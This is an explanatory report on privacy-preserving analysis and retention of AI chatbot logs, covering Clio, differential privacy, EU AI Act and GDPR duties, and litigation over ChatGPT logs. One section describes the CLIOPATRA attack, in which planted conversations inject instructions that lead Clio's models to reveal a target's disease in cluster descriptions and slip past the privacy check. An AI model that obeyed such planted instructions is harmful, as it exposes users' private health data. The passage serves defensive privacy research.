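At the shop, the facet for the boots conversation might be "asks whether a return is still possible". It would join hundreds of others in a cluster called "Questions about return deadlines".

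In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final descriptions. Clio also sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations into the right categories 94% of the time, and processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells customers that testing has confirmed the outputs contain "no identifiable private information". Tamkin and colleagues were more cautious, writing that no single layer is perfect and that mathematical guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions.

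The same privacy rules make mistakes harder to notice. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. If the shop asked "What did the assistant get wrong?", the model would probably find a fault in every conversation. The shop should allow the answer "nothing" and first test the question on invented conversations with known faults.

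Clio is also unsuitable for finding rare failures. If the minimum cluster size is 50, four wrong return periods in a month can't form a cluster of their own. For safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum size and the privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. The shop would need a similar exception to investigate the boots complaint.

#### An attack with planted conversations

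A minimum cluster size protects a customer only if the other conversations in the cluster are genuine. CLIOPATRA, the attack that Annamalai and colleagues published in March 2026, exploits this. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. The attacker can also open accounts with the AI service and read the published cluster descriptions. The attacker sends conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster, and includes instructions that lead Clio's models to mention the disease in the description. If the minimum size is 50, the target's conversation and 49 planted ones are enough to meet it.

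The researchers built their own copy of Clio and attacked 100 invented medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. Guessing from the known details alone gave the right disease in 22% of cases. The best version of the attack succeeded in 39% of cases when Clio used Claude models and 81% when it used Qwen models. An attacker who answered only when a description revealed a disease gave answers for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with Qwen, and almost all of these answers were correct.

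The attack becomes harder as the number of conversations grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version found the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had learned a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible score. Its explanations described age, gender and symptoms as too general to identify anyone.

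#### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described defences it was exploring. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The attacker would not know the research question or the sampling period in advance. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and get past automated and human review.

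Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the outputs of three studies. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project by its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover planted conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn a study's design in advance. Human reviewers might also miss the attack, because a version that disguised the disease as part of a harmless request worked about as often on Claude models.

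Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence, because the target's conversation also has to be in the sample. If a study includes one conversation in 2,000, an attack on a single conversation will fail at least 1,999 times in 2,000, however many conversations the attacker plants. A shop that analyses every conversation lacks this protection, and its log may be closer in size to the smaller tests. The shop should therefore keep free-text descriptions inside the company.

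#### Descriptions that quote customers

A description can also leak information without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, published in January 2026, Mehta planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted examples, they exposed a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and redacted the summaries. This removed every leak but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

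The redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings, so the result does not show that redaction would catch unfamiliar identifiers. The experiment also tested the two defences only together. It does support never quoting customers in a summary.

### Differential privacy

Replacing descriptions with counts can still expose individuals. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a cluster has 100 conversations, and 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The report leaves out the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Changes in a count can also expose someone. If the shop's count of relapses falls from 40 to 39 after it deletes one customer's records, anyone who knows about the deletion learns that this customer had a relapse.

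Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise. A method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and for any set of results *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

The parameter *ε* is often called the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The term *δ* is a very small allowance for exceptions. With *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0, adding or removing one record can make any published result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely.

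For a count, a common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually small and occasionally large. Its scale is the most that one record can change the count, divided by *ε*. One relapse changes the count by 1, so with *ε* = 0.5 the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The average error is then also 2, and 95% of errors are no larger than 6:

| Real number of relapses | Published number, 95% of the time | Average error |
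|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34 to 46 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 to 10 | 50% |

The noise is the same size whatever the count, so it obscures rare failures most. The published figures would almost certainly show a rise in relapses from 40 to 80, but if the rise were from 4 to 8, they would show a fall about 14% of the time. The shop could total a whole year's relapses before adding noise, which would give about 48 with the same error, but it would no longer see in which month a problem began.

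Publishing the same count again with new noise weakens the protection, because readers can average the noise away. The budgets add up, so 30 daily reports of one month's figure at *ε* = 0.5 each use a total of 15. The shop should calculate each noisy figure once and reuse it. Investigators who already have permission to open the records can use the exact count, since the noise only protects people from readers who can see only the published figure.

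#### Written summaries with a guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. The system finds cluster centres with a method that adds noise, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords alone. The privacy guarantee holds even if the models don't follow their privacy instructions, because the model that writes the summaries is never given a conversation.

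Urania's privacy protection reduces the detail in its results. Liu and colleagues compared the topics Urania found in a public set of chats with those found by a simplified version of Clio. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of Clio's topics at the weakest privacy setting, but only about 300 clusters and 8% of the topics at the strongest. Without noise it covered 91%, so most of the loss came from the privacy protection rather than the use of keywords. Even the strongest setting was fairly weak, since its parts add up to an *ε* of 5, which allows a factor of e^5, or about 148. When language models compared individual summaries, they chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but this comparison does not penalise Urania for topics it missed.

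Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With *ε* = 25, only 15% to 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. With *ε* = 50, all of them were again right when the system used Qwen. Both budgets are much larger than organisations normally use, so the first result shows that noise can stop this particular attack even when the formal guarantee is very weak.

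*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) describes a system that starts from themes chosen in advance, such as "long wait" or "friendly staff". The themes must come from public or separate data, because a theme name taken from the private texts could itself reveal private information. Each text adds a total weight of at most 1, divided among up to three themes in the main tests. The system adds noise to the totals and releases the ten largest, and a model writes a report from this "semantic plan". A program can then check the report's claims against the released figures.

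In tests on consumer complaints, beauty-product reviews and restaurant reviews, plans made by adding noise to every total kept most of the weight of the ten largest themes. A planted theme seldom appeared in the plan when only a few texts mentioned it. The wording of the reports changed more than the themes did. For complaints at *ε* = 1, reports written with and without noise shared 49% of their combined vocabulary but only 23% of their key phrases.

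On the complaints, a simpler report based on noisy counts of existing categories did about as well as the semantic plan. It scored slightly higher for coverage, insight and faithfulness, but each score was an average over only three reports. The shop could therefore begin with noisy counts of categories such as "wrong return period" and "wrong price". Fixed categories and fixed themes cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has listed, whereas Urania can, but only if the failure is common enough to form a cluster.

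#### Protecting a conversation or a customer

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but many customers have several. If a customer has ten conversations, each protected with *ε* = 0.5, the combined limit for that customer is *ε* = 5. Removing all ten could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148, compared with 1.65 for a single conversation. Someone might learn that the customer uses the assistant often, even if no single conversation is visible.

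To protect all of a customer's records together, the shop has to limit how many relapses each customer can add to the count. If the limit is *B*, the scale of the noise becomes *B*/*ε*. With *B* = 5 and *ε* = 0.5, the scale is 10 and 95% of errors are within 30, so a real count of 40 would usually be reported as between 10 and 70. With *B* = 1, the noise is no larger than in the table, but the figure counts affected customers rather than relapses.

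Razeghi applies the same idea to themes by adding up all of one person's contributions and scaling them down if the total exceeds *B*. In tests on the two sets of reviews with *B* = 1, plans made by adding noise to every total still kept nearly all the weight of the largest themes. This works well for common themes, to which many people contribute, but does not help with a failure that affects only four customers.

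### A retention schedule for the shop

Deleting data protects customers from later misuse or theft, but each deletion also ends some kinds of investigation. Subject to any periods that the law sets, the shop could use this schedule:

| What the shop keeps | How long | Who can read it | What the shop cannot find out after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content: prompt, memories, documents, reasoning, reply and embeddings | 90 days, or until a complaint is closed | Investigators with approval for a specific case | What exactly the customer was told; whether a new model would make the same error; whether a grader's label was right |
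| Attribution scores, grader labels, version numbers and keyed customer codes | Two years | Analysts | Which replies failed; how many different customers were affected; which cases changed from pass to fail after an update |
| Monthly totals by model version and type of failure | Ten years | All staff, with noise added | Long-term trends |

The 90-day retention period allows time for the customer to discover the error. A customer who believes the promise of 60 days may try to return the boots on the last day and only then learn that the promise was wrong. If the shop deleted conversations after 30 days, the evidence would be gone before the customer had a reason to complain.

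The shop has to run any ablations it may need before it deletes the full content. It should store the scores by type and identifier, for example "memory entry 418, return period: 5.14", without quoting the entry. Even these records can be sensitive, because a label such as "health detail influenced reply" reveals something about the customer without any of the original text.

The deletion also prevents the shop from regrading old replies when it adopts a new grader. To reduce this problem, the shop can run both graders on the latest 90 days of replies before the switch and compare their counts.

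For its regression set, the shop can write a version of the boots case with an invented customer and no injury. It should compare the two versions while it still has both. If the assistant says "60 days" about equally often in both, the shop can keep the invented version for as long as it is useful and delete the real one on schedule. If the error is much rarer in the invented version, one of the removed details contributed to it, and the invented version needs a similar but fictional detail.

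After two years, the shop can analyse only the totals it chose to calculate. It can't find out whether returning customers had more relapses than new ones unless it counted the two groups separately. Calculating every possible breakdown in advance isn't a good solution. If the shop divides 40 relapses among ten product groups, each group has four on average, and noise of the same size could hide a doubling in any of them.

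## What the law requires to be kept, deleted or disclosed

The shop chose to keep conversations for 90 days because a customer may need that long to discover a wrong answer. The law can require a longer or shorter period. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may hold and for how long. Courts can also order a company to preserve its logs or hand them over, whatever it has promised its users.

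### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The Act's logging duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under the safety laws in Annex I.

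Answering questions about returns is not on the list, so the Act does not require logging for the shop's assistant. Nor does it require logging for most general chatbots, writing tools and coding assistants, though companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties. The classification depends on what a system is for, so if the shop used the same language model to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, that tool would be high-risk. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as some that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people.

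The Act's transparency duties still apply to the shop's assistant, which has to make clear that it is an AI unless this is obvious. These duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main requirement. The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its logs must cover events relevant to three tasks:

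- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- monitoring by the provider, the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, after release;
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, during operation.

Article 12 lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a shortlisting tool has to decide which events are relevant. The article does not mention prompts, retrieved passages or memory entries, so a log of version changes, errors and staff interventions might satisfy it without showing which part of the context led the tool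 to reject an applicant.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, quotes both articles. Banks and other financial institutions subject to rules on internal governance must keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Article 21 lets an authority demand the logs from the provider if it gives its reasons.

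Because of the words "under their control", the evidence can be split between companies. If the shop bought its shortlisting tool, the seller might hold the record of each model call while the shop held the recruiters' decisions. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The shop should therefore secure access to the seller's records in its contract before an applicant complains.

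### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, though many guides still give their original start date of August 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start for Annex III systems.

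| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. None of its recitals, which explain the amendments, describes a change to the content of Articles 12, 19 or 26. However, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit some duties, including logging by providers, for Annex I products whose safety laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

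Systems already on the market get a longer exemption. If a seller puts a shortlisting tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

This exemption is hard to apply to generative AI because companies often replace the model or rewrite the prompt, and the Omnibus does not specify whether either counts as a significant change in design. A company relying on the exemption would need dated records of its model and prompt versions to show what had changed, but it might not know about a change its model provider made without notice.

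### Two draft standards

Technical standards should give companies more detail than Article 12 does. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on several topics, including logging, according to its *General FAQ*. Following these standards is voluntary, but if a company follows one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company complies with the requirements the standard covers.

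The two standards that deal with logging are ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on what AI systems should log, and prEN 18229-1, a European one that links logging to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, in which national members comment. By October the only harmonised standard published for the Act was one on quality management, according to the regularly updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The others were still in development.

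The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the final vote if its enquiry result is positive. They will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so companies may first have to work with a standard with known faults.

#### What the drafts add

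The draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists events that should trigger a log entry, including user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, model drift and human oversight. The clause-by-clause summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) adds that entries contain timestamps, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user identifiers. Outsiders may receive logs only if they can store them securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

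The European draft bases the retention period on the harm a system could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A rejected applicant might not learn for a year that the hiring tool had disadvantaged older people, so keeping logs for six months would not be enough. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. Logging a recruiter's missed review, for example, would close a small part of the gap in interaction traces.

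The draft's definition of traceability is narrower than the shop's idea of tracing an answer. For the purposes of Article 12, it means that an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The boots assistant could pass this check despite giving the wrong number, because it ran an approved version and answered a question about returns, as the shop intended.

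### Limits under the GDPR

The GDPR applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and the Omnibus restates that the AI Act leaves it intact, apart from narrow exceptions. Each of these four GDPR rules affects a different field of the boots record:

| Rule | Field | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation: hold only the personal data that the purpose requires | Memory read: name, foot injury, "60 days" | The shop needs the return period to trace the error, but usually not the injury |
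| Purpose limitation: do not reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the original purpose | Rendered prompt | The shop may examine the conversation to find the fault, but not to sell the customer insoles |
| Storage limitation: keep identifiable data no longer than the purpose requires | Output | The shop deletes the reply, or makes it anonymous, once no investigation or likely complaint requires it |
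| Right to erasure: delete a person's data on request in certain cases | Feedback: complaint of 23 September | The shop may refuse while it needs the complaint to establish or defend a legal claim |

The GDPR sets no standard retention period, so the shop has to be able to justify its choice of 90 days. It also has to define its purpose carefully, because the purpose determines what data is necessary. "Improving our services" could justify keeping almost anything, whereas "finding out why a customer received a wrong return period" could justify keeping the mention of the injury only in a disputed conversation, and only until the investigators have ruled it out as a cause.

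Recording the injury needs additional justification because it is health data. The GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a legal claim. The shop would have needed an exception before its assistant saved the note in April. Without one, the memory entry would be unlawful even if the shop masked the injury in the log.

The GDPR also covers the scores and labels that the shop keeps for two years, because the shop can still link their keyed codes to customers. Only figures that nobody can reasonably trace to a person fall outside it.

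The boots customer can also use the GDPR to ask the shop for a copy of their personal data, and the shop normally has to answer within a month. The copy should include the memory note, so the customer could discover the outdated "60 days" without going to court. The shop may withhold trade secrets, which might include parts of its system prompt.

### Keeping a log and minimising it

The AI Act and the GDPR each make exceptions for other laws. The AI Act requires six months of logs unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, except where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data. If a rejected applicant asks the shop in the second month to delete everything about the application, the shop could cite the AI Act as a reason to keep the log, and the applicant could reply that the Act gives way to the GDPR.

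The shop can avoid most of this conflict by separating events from content. For each application, the shortlisting tool would record the time, a random applicant code, the system version, the result and whether a recruiter changed it. The shop would keep these entries for at least six months. It would store the CV, the prompt and the model's reply separately, under their own encryption key, until the period for challenging a hiring decision had passed. If the shop accepts the erasure request, it can destroy that key and the link between the code and the applicant's name. The event log would still show which version ran and how often recruiters overruled it.

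The shop has kept what Article 12 requires if "logs" means only records of events. If the term also covers the text that the tool received, the shop has deleted part of a log before the six months were over. The European draft's definition of traceability partly supports the narrower reading, since a version number can show which system was running. But an authority may need to see some of the text to check that the tool stayed within its intended purpose. Neither law settles the question, but the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, among others, which would be the natural place to answer it. AESIA advises companies to delete logs securely after a suitable period to avoid breaching data protection law.

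According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what to log until the system is running. The European draft has a section on continually reassessing which events to log, which suggests that a company could start with the fields that known risks require and add a field when an incident shows that it was missing. This is more defensible than recording everything, which data minimisation forbids for personal data. However, the first incident of a new kind may remain unexplained.

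#### A special rule for finding bias

The European Union used the Omnibus to settle one such conflict in more detail. A company may sometimes use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The AI Act already allowed this for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to other AI systems, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

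Before using the data, the company must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse and access, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. No other party may receive or access the data, which appears to rule out sending it to an outside company for grading.

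The shop could rely on this rule to investigate whether its assistant unlawfully disadvantages customers with disabilities, but not to study return periods in general.

### Court orders over ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit can also override a deletion schedule. The best-known example is a group of copyright cases in New York in which The New York Times, other publishers and authors allege that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission.

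On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The publishers argued that the logs could show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and that people who used it to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order was burdensome, rested on speculation and forced it to break its privacy commitments. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June.

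OpenAI normally removes deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep them in a separate store, hidden from view, for free, Plus, Pro and Team users and many business customers of its API. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were exempt. OpenAI could stop preserving newly deleted chats on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep some of the data it had already set aside.

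#### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search these and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% were irrelevant and that whole conversations expose more than single replies. The publishers said they needed all 20 million to measure how often ChatGPT copied their articles and to answer OpenAI's defence of fair use, under which some unlicensed copying is legal.

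In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details. Wang refused to reconsider on 2 December, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) summarises the reasoning: the logs were relevant, the demand was proportionate, and anonymisation and a protective order reduced the risk to privacy. A protective order restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, so it contains no conversations that began after the preservation order.

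Wang reached the opposite result when OpenAI asked for records of The New York Times's own use of generative AI. The newspaper said it would have to review more than 80,000 log entries for confidential legal material, which Wang estimated would take more than 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. Wang found the logs irrelevant to the central issue, and the demand disproportionate even if they had been relevant. The two rulings are compatible because ChatGPT's outputs were direct evidence of possible copying and the newspaper's internal use was not.

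The estimate works out to about one minute per entry. At that speed, checking the anonymisation of 20 million conversations by hand would take about 325,000 hours, so OpenAI had to rely mainly on software to remove identifying details. The protective order matters because it still restricts the lawyers and experts if the software has missed something.

If the shop promises to delete conversations after 90 days, the promise should include an exception for legal duties. The shop also needs a way to suspend deletion of particular records as soon as it expects a dispute. If the boots customer threatens to sue, the shop should preserve the September conversations, memory entry 418 and the relevant policy versions. It has no reason to stop deleting other customers' chats unless a court orders it to. A practical reason to minimise data is that a court cannot order the shop to produce data that it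 never recorded, or that it properly deleted before it had any duty to keep it.

### Human reviewers, police and opposing lawyers

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have brought a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI misled users about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The suit will represent other users only if a court allows it.

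OpenAI has said that staff can review conversations that software flags as possibly involving dangerous behaviour, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). That much is undisputed, and the lawsuit is about who else reads conversations, how many they read and what users agreed to. The shop faces the same questions when it asks people to check its grader's labels. If it hires a contractor for this, the GDPR requires it to tell customers what kinds of recipients receive their data.

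TechSpot also describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued four social media companies over harm to his mental health, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about something his father had said about a possible settlement. A partner at a law firm involved in the case said the messages did not affect the outcome.

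In a Florida criminal case, OpenAI itself contacted the FBI after a user repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Police found that he had also sent her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. OpenAI says it may contact the police when reviewers find an imminent and credible risk to others, but it has not said how often it does so. In response to requests from governments and police, it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

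Conversations with a chatbot generally lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist. Police can also find chats on a person's phone without asking the AI company, so deleting them from the company's servers may not remove every copy.

### Chat logs in a bankruptcy sale

A company's logs can also pass to a new owner. In November 2026, chat logs from 20 million users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, became part of a US Chapter 11 bankruptcy sale, according to *AI Weekly* from EPIC, a privacy organisation. People often tell such characters private things. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called the sale one of the biggest "nightmare" scenarios. Calli Schroeder of EPIC said bankruptcy lets a company "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

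Schroeder's description is somewhat overstated. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal data, US bankruptcy law allows a sale that breaks this promise only after a privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court holds a hearing. But the court can still approve the sale. Many privacy policies also allow transfers when the business changes hands, in which case this safeguard gives users little help.

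Deleting old conversations before a sale protects users better than a promise about what the buyer will do with them. The buyer may use any conversation the shop has kept in ways the customer never expected, but it cannot read an encrypted conversation if the shop has already destroyed every copy of the key.
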